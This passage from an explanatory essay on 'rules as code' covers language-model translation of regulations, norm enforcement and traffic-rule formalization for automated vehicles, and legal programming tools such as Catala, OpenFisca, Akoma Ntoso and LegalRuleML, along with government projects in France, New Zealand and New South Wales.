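| o3, one passage at a time | 57 | 36 | 69% |
| GPT-4o, one passage at a time | 47 | 32 | 62% |
| GPT-4o, all passages at once | 36 | 29 | 56% |
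| GPT-4o after further training (best version) | 45 | 36 | 69% |

None of the setups matched more than 69% of the expert's rules. An earlier program based on grammatical analysis had reported 67%, but its developers had counted only 36 rules in the expert encoding, so the two figures aren't comparable. The models made no errors in distinguishing duties, permissions and prohibitions in this comparison. They date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may translate better. But better translation may not add much accuracy. On American telemarketing rules, *Code-as-Auditor* (2026), a system that converts regulations into code, scored 92.0%, while GPT-5 scored 90.7%.

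The most persistent problem was inconsistent naming. The expert encoding used one statement, "resolvable15Days", wherever a rule in the Code depends on whether the company can resolve a complaint within 15 days. The models used variants such as "resolveIn15Days" and "resolvedBy15Days" in different passages, and a program treats these names as unrelated. When the researchers gave the models a list of the names already in use, the models reused them more often, but also in places where they did not belong.

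The rule on closing complaints failed in a similar way. The models correctly made the permission to close depend on a statement that the company had complied with clause 8.2.1(c), but their rules for clause (c) never produced that statement, so they could never permit closing a complaint on this basis. Horner and colleagues also left priorities out of the study because the passages needed so few. But in the logic as they describe it, the ban on closing complaints and the permission to close one with consent would block each other without a priority between them.

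Some of the apparent errors came from the expert encoding. Clause 8.2.1(b) requires the company to explain its internal procedures to customers who are unhappy with its timeframes or want their complaint treated as urgent. The expert wrote rules only for the first group. Some models covered both groups, and the comparison counted their extra rules as mistakes.

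## Traffic rules for automated vehicles and other agents that reason about norms

Regorous, the program in the telecommunications trial, checks a procedure before any customer complains, so the company has time to correct it. An automated car, however, has to work out what the law requires while it is moving. Long before cars could drive themselves, researchers studied this kind of decision in multi-agent systems, where many programs with their own goals trade, negotiate or share resources. In this field, a norm is any rule that obliges, forbids or permits an agent to do something.

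### Barriers and inspectors

Regimentation makes it impossible to violate a norm, as when a railway installs a barrier that opens only for a ticket. Enforcement lets agents break a norm, then detects and punishes the violation, as when a railway lets anyone board and sends an inspector through the train. *Governing Governance* (2017) adds a second penalty to the inspector example. A passenger without a ticket should pay a fine, and a guard should remove from the train anyone who refuses to pay.

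With regimentation, nobody has to watch for violations or punish them. But it works only where someone can build the barrier, and *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) notes that regimenting every action is often difficult or impossible. A barrier also cannot allow for exceptions that its builder did not foresee. *Governing Governance* gives the example of an agent that needs to break the speed limit in an emergency, which a car with a fixed limiter could not do. Enforcement leaves room for such cases, but somebody has to notice the breach. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) distinguishes a single authority that polices everyone, agents that police one another, and agents that police themselves.

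In 1993 Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot, who had worked on the nationality program, explained when a system should represent violations. If its designer can guarantee that everyone complies, a description of how the system behaves is enough. Otherwise the specification has to separate duties from facts, as with the castle's closing rule. For example, a library specification that describes readers only as returning books on time cannot express the rules on fines and suspensions, which apply only to readers who don't.

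Electronic institutions, which Carles Sierra, Pablo Noriega and others in Barcelona developed from the late 1990s, rely mostly on regimentation. Their first model was a Spanish fish auction, in which the auctioneer calls out falling prices until a buyer accepts one. Each trading program communicates through another program, called a governor, which passes on only the messages that the rules allow at that moment. A buyer can therefore bid while the auctioneer is calling prices, but not after the sale has closed. Buyers could still break one rule, by bidding more than their credit covered. The market fined a buyer that did this and expelled it if it could not pay.

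### How an agent decides

When an automated delivery van is stuck behind a broken-down lorry on a road with a solid centre line, its software first has to recognise that the ban on crossing the line applies, and then decide whether to adopt the ban as a reason for action. Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg, in *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, propose a design that represents obligations and norms separately from goals, so an agent can recognise a norm without pursuing it. Next the software weighs the ban against its delivery deadline and against other norms, such as a duty not to block traffic. If it crosses the line, it may then have to make up for the breach, for example by reporting it.

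The BOID architecture, which Broersen, Dastani and colleagues introduced in 2001, is a design for the weighing step. The name stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, each of which is a separate component of the agent. With no intentions yet, the van's rules might be:

```
beliefs:      if not cross_line   then late
obligations:  if solid_line       then not cross_line
              if cross_line       then report_it
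desires:      if behind_lorry     then cross_line
```

In a simplified version of the method, the program starts from the facts, "solid_line" and "behind_lorry", and goes through the components in a fixed order. It applies the first unused rule whose condition holds and whose conclusion contradicts nothing derived so far. It adds the conclusion to the facts and starts again, until no such rule is left.

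If obligations come before desires, the program derives "not cross_line" and then "late". The desire to cross contradicts "not cross_line", so the van waits. If desires come before obligations, the program derives "cross_line", skips the ban, and then derives "report_it". An agent that puts obligations before desires is called "social", and one that does the opposite is called "selfish".

One fixed order is a crude way to obey traffic law, because the social van would wait behind the lorry even with an ambulance behind it, while the selfish van would cross any line. The selfish van's conclusions include a duty to report but no statement that it broke a rule. The program would have to record the violation separately to keep the distinction Jones and Sergot wanted.

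### A safe distance

Traffic law is a promising subject for formalization because drivers need clear rules to coordinate with one another, but some of its basic terms are vague. German drivers, for example, must normally keep far enough back to stop if the car ahead suddenly brakes. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) first wrote the rules with "safe distance" as an undefined term. They then defined it in numbers and verified that step with a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

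A common definition uses the distance that each car needs to stop:

```
d = v_r·t + v_r²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b)
```

Here d is the gap needed in metres, and v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars in metres per second. The rear driver's reaction time is t, in seconds, and b is the rate at which both cars brake, in metres per second squared. The rear car travels v_r·t during the reaction time and another v_r²/(2b) while braking to a stop. The front car travels v_f²/(2b) while braking, which reduces the gap needed.

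Suppose the rear car travels at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and the front car at 25, the reaction time is one second, and both brake at 8 metres per second squared. The gap is 30 + 56.25 − 39.06, or about 47 metres, and the cars end up just touching. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| As above | 47 m |
| The rear car is automated and reacts in 0.3 seconds | 26 m |
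| The rear car is heavily loaded and brakes at only 6 m/s² | 66 m |
| The front car hits an obstacle and stops dead | 86 m |

The general rule in the German traffic code gives no reaction time or braking rate. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, suggest that traffic rules are imprecise because courts must be able to decide cases with little evidence, whereas an automated car records the scene around it. But the recording supplies only speeds and distances, so someone still has to choose the reaction time and braking rate.

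### Rules that extend over time

Maierhofer and colleagues set out nine rules for German motorways in their 2020 paper and published a longer list online. They first extracted the rules from the traffic code, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and lawyers' advice. They then restated each rule precisely in ordinary language so that lawyers could check it, defined its terms mathematically, and wrote the formula. They chose metric temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "at some time in the last three seconds" to ordinary logic. In words, their formula for safe distance is:

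```
always:
    if   car o is in the same lane as the automated car
    and  o is in front of it
    and  not [o began to cut in within the last t_c seconds]
    then the automated car keeps a safe distance from o
```

The third condition is an exception that gives the automated car t_c seconds to restore the gap after another driver cuts in. In the English version, the exception applies only if the other driver made the gap unsafe. The formula omits this requirement, so it also excuses an automated car that speeds up towards a car that had left plenty of room when it cut in.

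Another rule forbids the automated car from driving faster than traffic in the lanes to its left, which in effect bans overtaking on the right. The exceptions include queues and congestion, where the car may go only slightly faster, so whoever formalizes the rule must also choose a number for "slightly".

The researchers tested their formulas on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. This shows whether a program can apply the formulas to real traffic, but not whether they are legally correct. When a human driver violates a formula, either the driver broke the law or the formula is stricter than a court would be, and the recording isn't enough to tell which.

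*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, extended the work to junctions. They assigned each traffic sign a number for each direction of travel. A stop sign gives 1, a give-way sign 2, a junction without signs 3, and a priority road going straight ahead 5. The car with the higher number goes first. They tested these rules on more than 2,000 recorded and simulated road users. To keep the task manageable, they left out pedestrians, cyclists, buses, rail vehicles and police signals, which are part of what makes junctions difficult.

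A larger project involving a carmaker and a law firm, described in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023), formalized 111 rules for German motorways. Because the rules contain vague terms, the team wrote two versions of each, one that detects only clear compliance and one that detects only clear violations. With the figures in the table above, a program might count any gap over 86 metres as compliance and any gap under 26 metres as a violation, and leave anything in between unclassified. This resembles Hart's distinction between a settled core and a doubtful penumbra, although people still have to decide where the penumbra begins.

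### Overtaking in Queensland

Temporal formulas usually include exceptions among a rule's conditions, as the cut-in rule does. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues, in *Validation of Autonomous Vehicle Overtaking under Queensland Road Rules*, instead used defeasible deontic logic, the method of the telecommunications trial, in which an exception is a separate rule with higher priority. Queensland drivers, who keep to the left, must not overtake on the left, but they may pass a vehicle that is signalling and turning right if it is safe to do so. Simplified, this becomes:

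```
r1:  vehicle_ahead(v)                      =>  [O] not pass_on_left(v)
r2:  vehicle_ahead(v), turning_right(v),
     safe_to_pass(v)                       =>  [P] pass_on_left(v)

priority:  r2 > r1
```

The encoding shows how the exception works, but other software has to determine whether "safe_to_pass" is true. According to *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022), Bhuiyan's system took this information from a structured description of the car's surroundings. Bhuiyan tested it on simulated overtaking manoeuvres and had experts interpret the simulations. In a later evaluation, the group ran 40 experiments on eight traffic scenarios, far fewer than the German recordings.

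### Why a car needs more than the rules

*Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* also cites a 2017 study by Henry Prakken, one of the researchers behind ASPIC+, of the challenges that Dutch traffic law poses for automated cars. Prakken thought that existing logics could handle most of the structure of this law. The rules are precise by legal standards, fairly few in number, and seldom change. They do conflict, but the regulations rank many of them. For example, traffic signs override general rules, and a police officer's instructions override both.

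He suggested first encoding the rules with their priorities, as the law does, and then having a program convert these into explicit exceptions. A duty to keep right would become:

```
keep to the rightmost lane
    if driving on a public road
    and not [exception to the keep-right rule]

exception to the keep-right rule
    if in a traffic jam on a motorway

exception to the keep-right rule
    if an officer directs the car elsewhere
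```

An engineer who wants the car to choose the fastest lane in a traffic jam can then point to the exact exception that allows it.

This works only for exceptions that someone has written down. Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act forbids anyone to endanger or impede traffic. Prakken pointed out that the article both prohibits dangerous behaviour that no specific rule covers and creates an exception to any specific rule that would be dangerous to follow. A programmer can't list these exceptions in advance. Driving too cautiously can also break Article 5. Californian police once stopped a self-driving Google car for holding up traffic at 24 miles per hour in a 35-mile zone, and Prakken judged that this would have violated the article too.

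Dutch liability law demands even more care. The owner of a motor vehicle must compensate an injured pedestrian or cyclist unless the accident was beyond the driver's control, and courts almost never accept this defence when the victim is under 14. Drivers must therefore anticipate other people's mistakes, such as a child running into the road. The care required depends on details like bus stops, parked cars and the weather. Prakken found the court decisions too varied to yield clear rules. He also doubted that models of legal argument such as HYPO would help, because a car must decide how to drive and has no opponent to argue with.

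Drivers also have good reasons to break specific rules. In one of Prakken's examples, a driver illegally changes lanes to pass a stationary vehicle when nothing is coming, though this is socially acceptable. Dutch law may excuse someone who carefully drives through a red light to get an injured person to hospital. Prakken concluded that the rules should guide an automated vehicle's behaviour without fully determining it. An engineer who accepts this has to decide which illegal manoeuvres the car may perform.

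He compared three ways to build such a car: designing it so that it cannot behave unlawfully (regimentation), giving it rules to reason with, or training it on examples until it drives lawfully. He thought regimentation was unrealistic for complex traffic because nobody can predict everything the car will meet. Training avoids that problem but doesn't guarantee lawful behaviour. In his view, even a trained car needs a formal version of the law, because engineers have to test whether its behaviour is lawful, and that often depends on how several rules interact.

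### Language models and the solid white line

Language models could reduce the work of writing that formal version. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes an early system, TR2MTL, that used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to turn German and Vienna Convention rules into metric temporal logic. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026), Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues tried to do without the human review that such systems usually include. They prompted GPT-4.1 (2025) to translate 20 rules from German court decisions about the solid white line into Prolog.

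The courts have been strict about reasons for crossing a solid line. A driver must not cross one to pass a car that is waiting to turn left, or to identify someone who has committed a harmless offence. But a driver may cross one that marks only the edge of the carriageway.

The researchers compared three prompts. One contained 19 worked examples, and another contained the same examples with all the rules reworded in a stricter form of English. The third had no examples but told the model to work in stages, first identifying who must or must not do what, then describing the scene, including facts the rule leaves unstated, and finally writing the code. All three prompts included a list of 60 ready-made terms from earlier hand-written encodings. Experts marked the staged prompt's translations correct for 15 of 20 rules, against 12 for the plain examples and 11 for the reworded ones. The three-rule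 lead is small, and the staged prompt got two rules wrong that the reworded examples got right.

None of the three prompts produced a correct translation of the rule that a driver must not start to overtake in a lane too narrow to do so without crossing the line, because the translations omitted the link between the width and the ban. All three also failed on the rule that a pedestrian may expect no vehicle to come from the left on the far side of the line. This expectation is neither a duty nor a permission to do anything, so it fits the usual deontic operators badly. The model replaced vague terms with labels such as "safe_distance", for which an engineer would still have to supply a formula like the one above. It tended to turn "Stop until the light turns green" into a permanent ban, since plain Prolog has no built-in way to express "until".

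Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, used a language model to find the rules that apply to a given scene. They divided five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions and had a small model, Qwen3-8B, label each one from a list of 227 tags, such as "T-intersection". Without further training, the model found 96% of the correct tags, but only 19% of the tags it chose were correct. For example, it tended to label any provision that mentioned traffic lights as one about intersections. The researchers then trained a short numerical prompt for each tag, which raised the F1 score to 0.80, compared with 0.51 for the best alternative.

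A provision applies to a scene only if the scene has all of the provision's tags. The model then rewrites the applicable provisions as lists of what the car must and must not do. Jian and colleagues compared these lists with their own for 896 types of scene and scored the overlap in wording at 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions. The best alternatives scored 0.36 and 0.39. Overlap in wording is a loose measure of legal accuracy, because "yield to oncoming traffic" and "yield to pedestrians" share words but are different duties.

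The team also installed the system as a monitor in cars at a Chinese competition for automated driving. The cars drove on real roads among simulated traffic, and the monitor compared their movements with the rules. Of the 20 driving systems tested, 17 crossed lane markings illegally, and more than half failed to give way to road users with priority, such as ambulances or pedestrians on a crossing. Experts confirmed these findings. Jian and colleagues suspect that many driving systems represent other road users only as physical objects, with no record of who has legal priority. However, the organisers had designed the 15 test scenes to provoke violations, and the entrants came from research institutions, so the results don't show how often commercial robotaxis break the law.

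## Programming French benefits and taxes

Tax and benefits laws mostly specify their own numbers, whereas traffic law leaves engineers to put a number on "safe distance". A French family's benefit depends on its income, where it lives and the ages of its children, and two officials with the same facts should calculate the same amount. In *Catala*, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) describe such laws as "algorithms in disguise".

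Governments still get the programs wrong. French military pay combined 174 bonuses and supplements, and the state had to scrap the software after three attempts to modernise it. Some families received a payment of three cents, and others learned years later that they owed the state enormous sums. Merigoux and colleagues blame a complete disconnect between the military statutes and the contractors who wrote the code. They found a milder form of the problem in French agencies, where the legal department turns the statute into a specification in ordinary French and programmers turn that into code, often without reading the statute. When the specification is ambiguous, the programmers spend hours on the phone to the lawyers.

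Catala is a programming language that lets lawyers and programmers work from the same document. The file contains the text of the law, with the code for each paragraph directly below it. A programmer writes the code while a lawyer explains the law and checks the result. The researchers do not expect lawyers to write Catala on their own.

### The sale of a house

Section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code exempts some of the profit from selling one's main home. The researchers used it as their test because a lawyer on the project rated it one of the hardest sections of the tax code. Under subsection (a), the seller must have owned the house, and lived in it as a main residence, for at least two of the five years before the sale.

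The programmer and the lawyer first declare the facts that the rules need, which raises questions that a reader of the statute could easily miss. For example, the two years of owning the house and the two years of living in it need not coincide. Someone could rent a house for two years, buy it, let it to a tenant for two years and sell it, and still qualify, so the program takes two separate lists of dates. The length of a year also has to be settled. A tax regulation counts it as 365 days, and because Catala had no built-in year, the programmer had to write "730 day" for two years.

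Subsection (b) then limits the exemption. In condensed form, the first two limits and their code look like this:

```
(b)(1)     The amount of gain excluded ... shall not exceed $250,000.

    definition gain_cap equals $250,000

(b)(2)(A)  Paragraph (1) shall be applied by substituting
           "$500,000" for "$250,000" if ...

    exception definition gain_cap
        under condition paragraph_A_applies
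        consequence equals $500,000
```

Paragraph (A) applies when a couple files a joint return, at least one spouse meets the ownership test, both meet the residence test, and neither has used the exemption for another sale in the previous two years. The word "exception" gives the second definition priority over the first. The table shows the result for four sellers, each with a gain of $300,000.

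| Seller | Paragraph that sets the limit | Limit | Taxable gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single person | (b)(1) | $250,000 | $50,000 |
| Couple who both lived there long enough | (b)(2)(A) | $500,000 | $0 |
| Couple of whom only one did | (b)(2)(B) | $250,000 | $50,000 |
| Widow who sells 18 months after her husband's death | (b)(4) | $500,000 | $0 |

The last two rows are harder to program. For the couple in the third row, paragraph (B) adds up the limits that the spouses would have had if they had never married, here $250,000 and $0. The program therefore has to run the rules for single people once for each spouse. The widow gets the higher limit only if the couple met the conditions of paragraph (A) just before her husband died, so the program has to apply (A) to the facts at that time.

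Statutes usually give the general rule first and the exceptions later, whereas programmers normally test for the most specific case first. Catala keeps the statute's order, so the code resembles the text, as Routen and Bench-Capon wanted thirty years earlier.

### When two exceptions apply

Catala works out an amount by checking the exceptions to its definition before the definition itself:

| Exceptions that apply | Result |
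|---|---|
| One | The value in the exception |
| None | The value in the base case, if its own condition holds |
| None, and the base case does not hold either | No value, and the program stops if it needs one |
| Two or more | The program stops and reports a conflict |

An exception can have its own exceptions, which the program handles in the same way. Yes-or-no conditions are false until a rule makes them true, but amounts have no automatic default. The treatment of conditions is similar to negation as failure in the nationality program, which treated unproved statements as false.

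If the programmer forgets the word "exception" in paragraph (A), the program still works for single sellers but stops on the first couple who qualify for the higher limit, because two definitions apply and neither has priority. It would also stop if the programmer left out the opening words of paragraph (B), which restrict that paragraph to couples who fail the test in (A). A couple who passed would then fall under both paragraphs, and the program would report a conflict even though both set the limit at $500,000.

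The defeasible logic of the telecommunications trial would draw neither conclusion from such a clash. An ordinary program with a chain of "if" statements applies the first one that fits and does not report that another also fits. Stopping is probably the safest choice when the output is a payment, although the family has to wait until someone repairs the code or finds that the statute contradicts itself.

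Merigoux and colleagues also used a theorem prover to prove that a central step in translating Catala into ordinary code preserves the program's meaning. The proof took about a month of one person's work. It does not cover whether the Catala code matches the statute.

To test how well lawyers can read it, the researchers showed the code for subsection (a) to 18 master's students in law who had never programmed. The code contained a deliberate error, a comparison sign that pointed the wrong way. After a short introduction and 15 minutes of questions, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required, and only two of the seven had spotted the error. Merigoux and colleagues call this very encouraging after a two-hour session. But the other five would have approved a wrong program, and lawyers are involved to catch such errors.

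Encoding is slow even in good conditions. The researchers and several American tax lawyers needed four two-hour sessions to encode about 15% of section 121, the part with its main exceptions. At that pace the whole section would take more than 50 hours, though they expected the rest to be easier. They estimated that a small team could encode the entire Internal Revenue Code in a few years, but this is a large extrapolation from part of one section.

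### What the French programs turned out to contain

As a complete example, Merigoux and colleagues encoded French family benefits, which the state pays to households with dependent children. The rules come from 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders, and the program is about 1,500 lines long, including the text of the law. The researchers ran test households through both their program and the state's online simulator, and the results agreed. The simulator could not handle a child in the custody of social services, so they read its public source code.

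The researchers found an error that their tests had missed. Family benefits are lower for households with high incomes, but article L755-12 exempts families with one child in the overseas territories from the income cap. The simulator's code applied the cap to these families, and its maintainers corrected it after the researchers reported the problem. Such an omission is easier to notice when the law is encoded article by article, because L755-12 would have no code under it.

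Housing benefit involves more money and is a harder case. According to Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani's *Règles, calcul et politique* (2022), it reaches more than 5.5 million recipients and costs about €18 billion a year. It consists of three benefits that France introduced in 1945, 1971 and 1977 and has reformed many times since. The researchers had no access to Cristal, the program that calculates it. *Rules, Computation and Politics* describes how they wrote their own version from the legal texts and met the officials who draft the housing rules. They identified three types of small programming choices that had gone unnoticed.

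Such a choice can arise in rounding. Suppose that a benefit equals 70% of the rent minus 3.7% of monthly income, and that the law requires officials to round down to a whole euro without specifying when. A tenant with a rent of €455 and an income of €910 is entitled to €318.50 minus €33.67, which is €284.83. A program that rounds only the result pays €284, while one that rounds each amount first pays €318 minus €33, or €285. Either programmer could claim to have followed the law, and a difference of one euro a month for half of the 5.5 million recipients would come to €33 million a year. A reconstruction can show where a programmer must make such a choice, but it is weaker evidence of what the agency's own programmers chose.

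Researchers have since tested the Catala version of housing benefit systematically for errors. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2025) describes a tool that runs the program on one invented household and records each condition the program checks. It then uses a solver to find a household that would change the result of one of those conditions, and repeats this until it has covered every branch. The tool generated hundreds of thousands of cases for housing benefit and section 132 of the US tax code. If the program stops because two exceptions clash or no rule applies, the team knows that something is wrong. But if it returns an amount, a lawyer still has to decide whether that amount is correct, and nobody can do this by hand for hundreds of thousands of cases.

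### The income tax program from 1990

The French tax code runs to about 3,500 pages, according to *Programming Languages and Law* (2022). The tax authority, the DGFiP, computes income tax with a program in M, a language it designed in 1990. Merigoux and colleagues counted 80,000 lines of M and another 6,000 lines of C, a general-purpose language. The C code manipulated tens of thousands of variables directly. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko, 2020) explains that the authority had resorted to such workarounds to implement recent changes in tax law. Fewer and fewer people understood the system. A French article on Catala from 2022 reproduces a line of the program and says that only the person who wrote it can tell which article of the tax code it models.

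Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko worked out how M behaves and built Mlang, a replacement for its compiler, the program that translates M into code a computer can run. Mlang also converts the tax program into Python and removes the need for the C workarounds. It passed the DGFiP's private tests, and according to their paper's published abstract, the authority was officially moving its production system to Mlang.

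Mlang keeps the old encoding and changes only the software that runs it. Passing the DGFiP's tests therefore shows that the new system computes the same tax as the old one. If a programmer misread an article of the law in 1995, both systems probably contain the mistake.

### How far agencies had gone by 2026

Catala has not got as far. Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (March 2026) lists two proofs of concept, one with the DGFiP and the other with CNAF, the national family benefits fund. These were trials, so it seems neither agency was yet using Catala to pay benefits or issue tax bills.

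Publicodes, a simpler French programming language, is widely used to give advice. An author breaks a calculation into short named rules. An example on its website takes a gross salary of €2,000 a month, sets contributions at 21.7% of it, and defines net salary as the difference, €1,566. Its developers report several million simulations a month on sites that include a government service for businesses and a labour-law site that calculates notice periods for retirement. An error in such a simulator may mislead people, but it doesn't by itself change what they owe or receive.

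### One household or all of them

The simulator with the overseas error ran on OpenFisca, an open-source project that began in the French administration in 2011. OpenFisca's main purpose is to estimate what a change in the rules would do to a whole population. Its authors write each tax or benefit as a Python formula that works on a long column of households at once. The following program applies that approach to section 121:

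```python
import numpy as np

gain  = np.array([300_000, 300_000, 600_000])
joint = np.array([False, True, True])

def taxable(single_cap):
    cap = np.where(joint, 500_000, single_cap)
    return np.maximum(gain - cap, 0)

print(taxable(250_000))
print(taxable(300_000))
```

The first line of output gives taxable gains of $50,000, $0 and $100,000 under current law. The second gives the taxable gains if Congress raised the limit for single sellers to $300,000, in which case the first household would owe nothing. In a real study, the households come from a survey or tax records, and each may stand for hundreds or thousands of others. Adding up the differences gives an estimate of the reform's cost. France's National Assembly has a service, LexImpact, that uses OpenFisca to estimate the effects of amendments.

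The program above leaves out paragraph (B), so it treats every couple as though both spouses had lived in the house long enough. Nothing in the code shows the omission, just as nothing in the simulator showed that L755-12 was missing. This may have little effect on a national estimate, because few couples fall under paragraph (B), but it matters a great deal to any of them who rely on the answer.

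The French state has also used OpenFisca to advise individuals. Mes Aides, a benefits simulator that ran on OpenFisca, started in 2014 to help people find benefits they had not claimed. Digital Government Hub's *Project Snapshot* (2022) reports that the government merged Mes Aides into a broader platform in 2020 after internal disputes over authority. Catala could also handle whole populations. Its compiled program for family benefits took half a millisecond per household, so a million households would take about eight minutes.

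### Labels for the text

Akoma Ntoso computes nothing. It is a standard for labelling the parts of a legal document, in the notation XML, so that software can tell an article number from a heading or a date. The name means "linked hearts" in the Akan language of West Africa, where the original work took place. OASIS, a consortium that publishes open technical standards, approved version 1.0 in 2018, as its own notice records. An invented article on housing benefit might look like this, without the header of the file:

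```xml
<article eId="art_5" period="#p2">
  <num>Article 5</num>
  <heading>Income limit</heading>
  <paragraph eId="art_5__para_1">
    <num>1.</num>
    <content>
      <p>From <date date="2026-01-01">1 January 2026</date>, the
         limit in <ref href="#art_3">Article 3</ref> is
         <quantity normalized="900">900 euros</quantity> a month.</p>
    </content>
  </paragraph>
</article>
```

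The nested tags record the structure, and each part has an identifier (`eId`) that other documents can cite. The `date` tag gives the day in a fixed format whatever the language of the text, and the `ref` tag turns "Article 3" into a link. The `period` label points to an entry in the header that gives the period when this wording is in force. But no tag records that 900 is a maximum, whose income counts towards it, or what happens to a tenant who earns €901.

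A complete document also has an address. Khodiyar (2026), in *USLM vs Akoma Ntoso*, gives the example `/akn/un/act/2011-11-22/10/eng@2013-12-19/!main`, which identifies the English version, dated 19 December 2013, of the United Nations' act number 10 of 22 November 2011. American federal law uses a related format called USLM.

Version 2.0 adds labels for schedules, courts, witnesses and foreign-language passages, a fuller structure for definitions, and support for non-Gregorian calendars. OASIS's *Public Review Open* (2026) describes these as refinements that leave the overall architecture unchanged. The public review closed on 20 April 2026 with no comments. Grant Vergottini, who co-edited both versions, says on his website that version 2.0 became an OASIS Standard in October 2026.

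### LegalRuleML

LegalRuleML, which OASIS approved in 2021, is the companion standard for the rules themselves. Governatori, whose group ran the telecommunications trial, helped to write it. A LegalRuleML file can mark a rule as strict or defeasible, label its conclusion as an obligation, permission or prohibition, and attach a penalty for breach. It can also rank rules. The priority that let the phone company close Ann's complaint once she consented, r2 over r1, would become:

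```xml
<lrml:Override over="#r2" under="#r1"/>
```

Each rule can include a link to the passage it formalizes, the name of the person who interpreted that passage, the jurisdiction and the relevant dates. A file can also hold competing readings of one clause, such as the two readings of the Australian clause on resolving and escalating complaints.

Few public authorities publish rules in LegalRuleML. Doing so commits an authority to an interpretation of the statute, which a claimant might then quote against it, whereas adding Akoma Ntoso tags leaves the wording unchanged. The official status of LegalRuleML encodings is unsettled in most countries. Encoding is also slow, and an agency would still need software to apply the rules, because LegalRuleML is a format for exchanging them. An agency that wants to calculate an amount of money can do so sooner with OpenFisca or its own program.

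### What tags offer a machine reader

Tagged text is useful to software even if nobody has formalized any of its rules. Suppose a tenant appeals against a decision of November 2025 and asks a language model for help. If the model works from a plain copy of today's law, it may apply the €900 limit, which was not yet in force. With the tags, a search program can select the wording that applied on the date of the decision, follow the link to Article 3, and add the definitions of the terms used there. The model then receives whole provisions with their correct numbers, which the tenant can look up. The model still has to interpret the provisions and can make mistakes.

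Tagging a text requires some legal judgement. StandICT.eu's *Akoma Ntoso Version 1.0* explains that whoever marks up a text must use legal analysis to identify exactly where each meaningful part begins and ends. Language models can now do much of this work. Vergottini's *Akoma Ntoso* (2026) collects 33 historical documents in the format, from the Code of Hammurabi to the Constitution of Kenya, all generated by AI. Vergottini warns that no person has thoroughly checked them and they may contain errors.

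## Rules as code in New Zealand, Australia and Germany

The French programmers encoded laws that Parliament had already passed. In early 2018 New Zealand's Service Innovation Lab, a government team, tried involving programmers earlier, in a three-week exercise called Better Rules. Policy staff, legislative drafters and programmers wrote rules together. They agreed on the concepts in a law and how those concepts relate, mapped the decisions that someone applying the law has to make, and wrote each rule as a plain statement. Drafters could then turn the statements into legal text while programmers turned them into code, and each group could show the other where a rule was unclear.

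### Two old Acts

They practised on two existing Acts. The Rates Rebate Act 1973 refunds part of the rates, the local property tax, to homeowners on low incomes. The refund is two-thirds of the amount by which the rates exceed $160, less $1 for every $8 of income above a threshold, up to a maximum. The threshold rises by $500 for each dependant. In Python, with a threshold and maximum close to those of 2018, the rule might be:

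```python
def rebate(rates, income, dependants=0):
    threshold = 25_000 + 500 * dependants
    reduction = max(0, income - threshold) / 8
    amount = 2 / 3 * (rates - 160) - reduction
    return round(max(0, min(amount, 630)), 2)

print(rebate(2_500, 30_000))
print(rebate(2_500, 36_000))
print(rebate(4_000, 36_000))
```

The program prints 630, 185.0 and 630. The last two homeowners both earn $36,000, but the one with the more expensive property gets more than three times as much. The income at which the rebate runs out also depends on the rates bill. It is $37,480 for someone who pays $2,500 in rates and $45,480 for someone who pays $4,000. A careful reader could work this out from the Act, but an official who runs the code can see it in seconds and ask whether anyone intended it.

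The Holidays Act 2003 was harder to write as code. It gives employees four weeks' paid leave a year, but if someone's hours vary, the employer and employee have to agree on what "genuinely constitutes a working week", so a programmer can record their agreement but can't calculate it.

In its report that March, the team concluded that a law is difficult to turn into code if its drafters did not have code in mind. This supports drafting text and code together, but the team did not test that approach on a new law, since the two Acts it used were 45 and 15 years old.

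Advocates often cite SmartStart, a New Zealand website for new parents, as the first result. Salsa Digital (2020), an Australian firm that sells rules-as-code services, writes that the site's creators used the method. But SmartStart opened in late 2016, before Better Rules, so encoded rules can account for only part of the site, most likely the part that helps parents find out which payments they can get.

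### An official version

*Cracking the code* (2020), a report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), brought the idea to other governments. It proposed that governments create an official version of their rules in a form that computers can use, so that every system applies them consistently. Under the proposal, governments would change how they make rules as well as how they publish them.

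The case for an official encoding is that each agency, bank and payroll company currently translates the same law separately. Digital Aotearoa, a small New Zealand project that began encoding the rules people most often ask citizens' advice offices about, says every department and regulated business is "taking a guess". An official encoding would replace many guesses with one, but if the official programmers misread the law, everyone would make the same mistake. At present, a difference between two programs can alert somebody to an error.

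### New South Wales

Pia Andrews, who had led the New Zealand lab, moved to the New South Wales government later in 2018, and the state became the next to test rules as code. Its Policy Lab first built a simple eligibility checker as a prototype. The state then produced a digital version of its Community Gaming Regulation 2020, which governs activities such as charity raffles, and let other software query the rules over the internet.

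The state's consumer agency, Fair Trading, built a public service on OpenFisca, the French rules engine. Salsa Digital's *About OpenFisca* (2022) describes a website that asks what kind of game a person wants to run, chooses further questions based on the answer, and reports whether the rules allow the game. The result is only advice, so an organiser who relies on a wrong answer may still break the regulation, or may cancel a lawful raffle.

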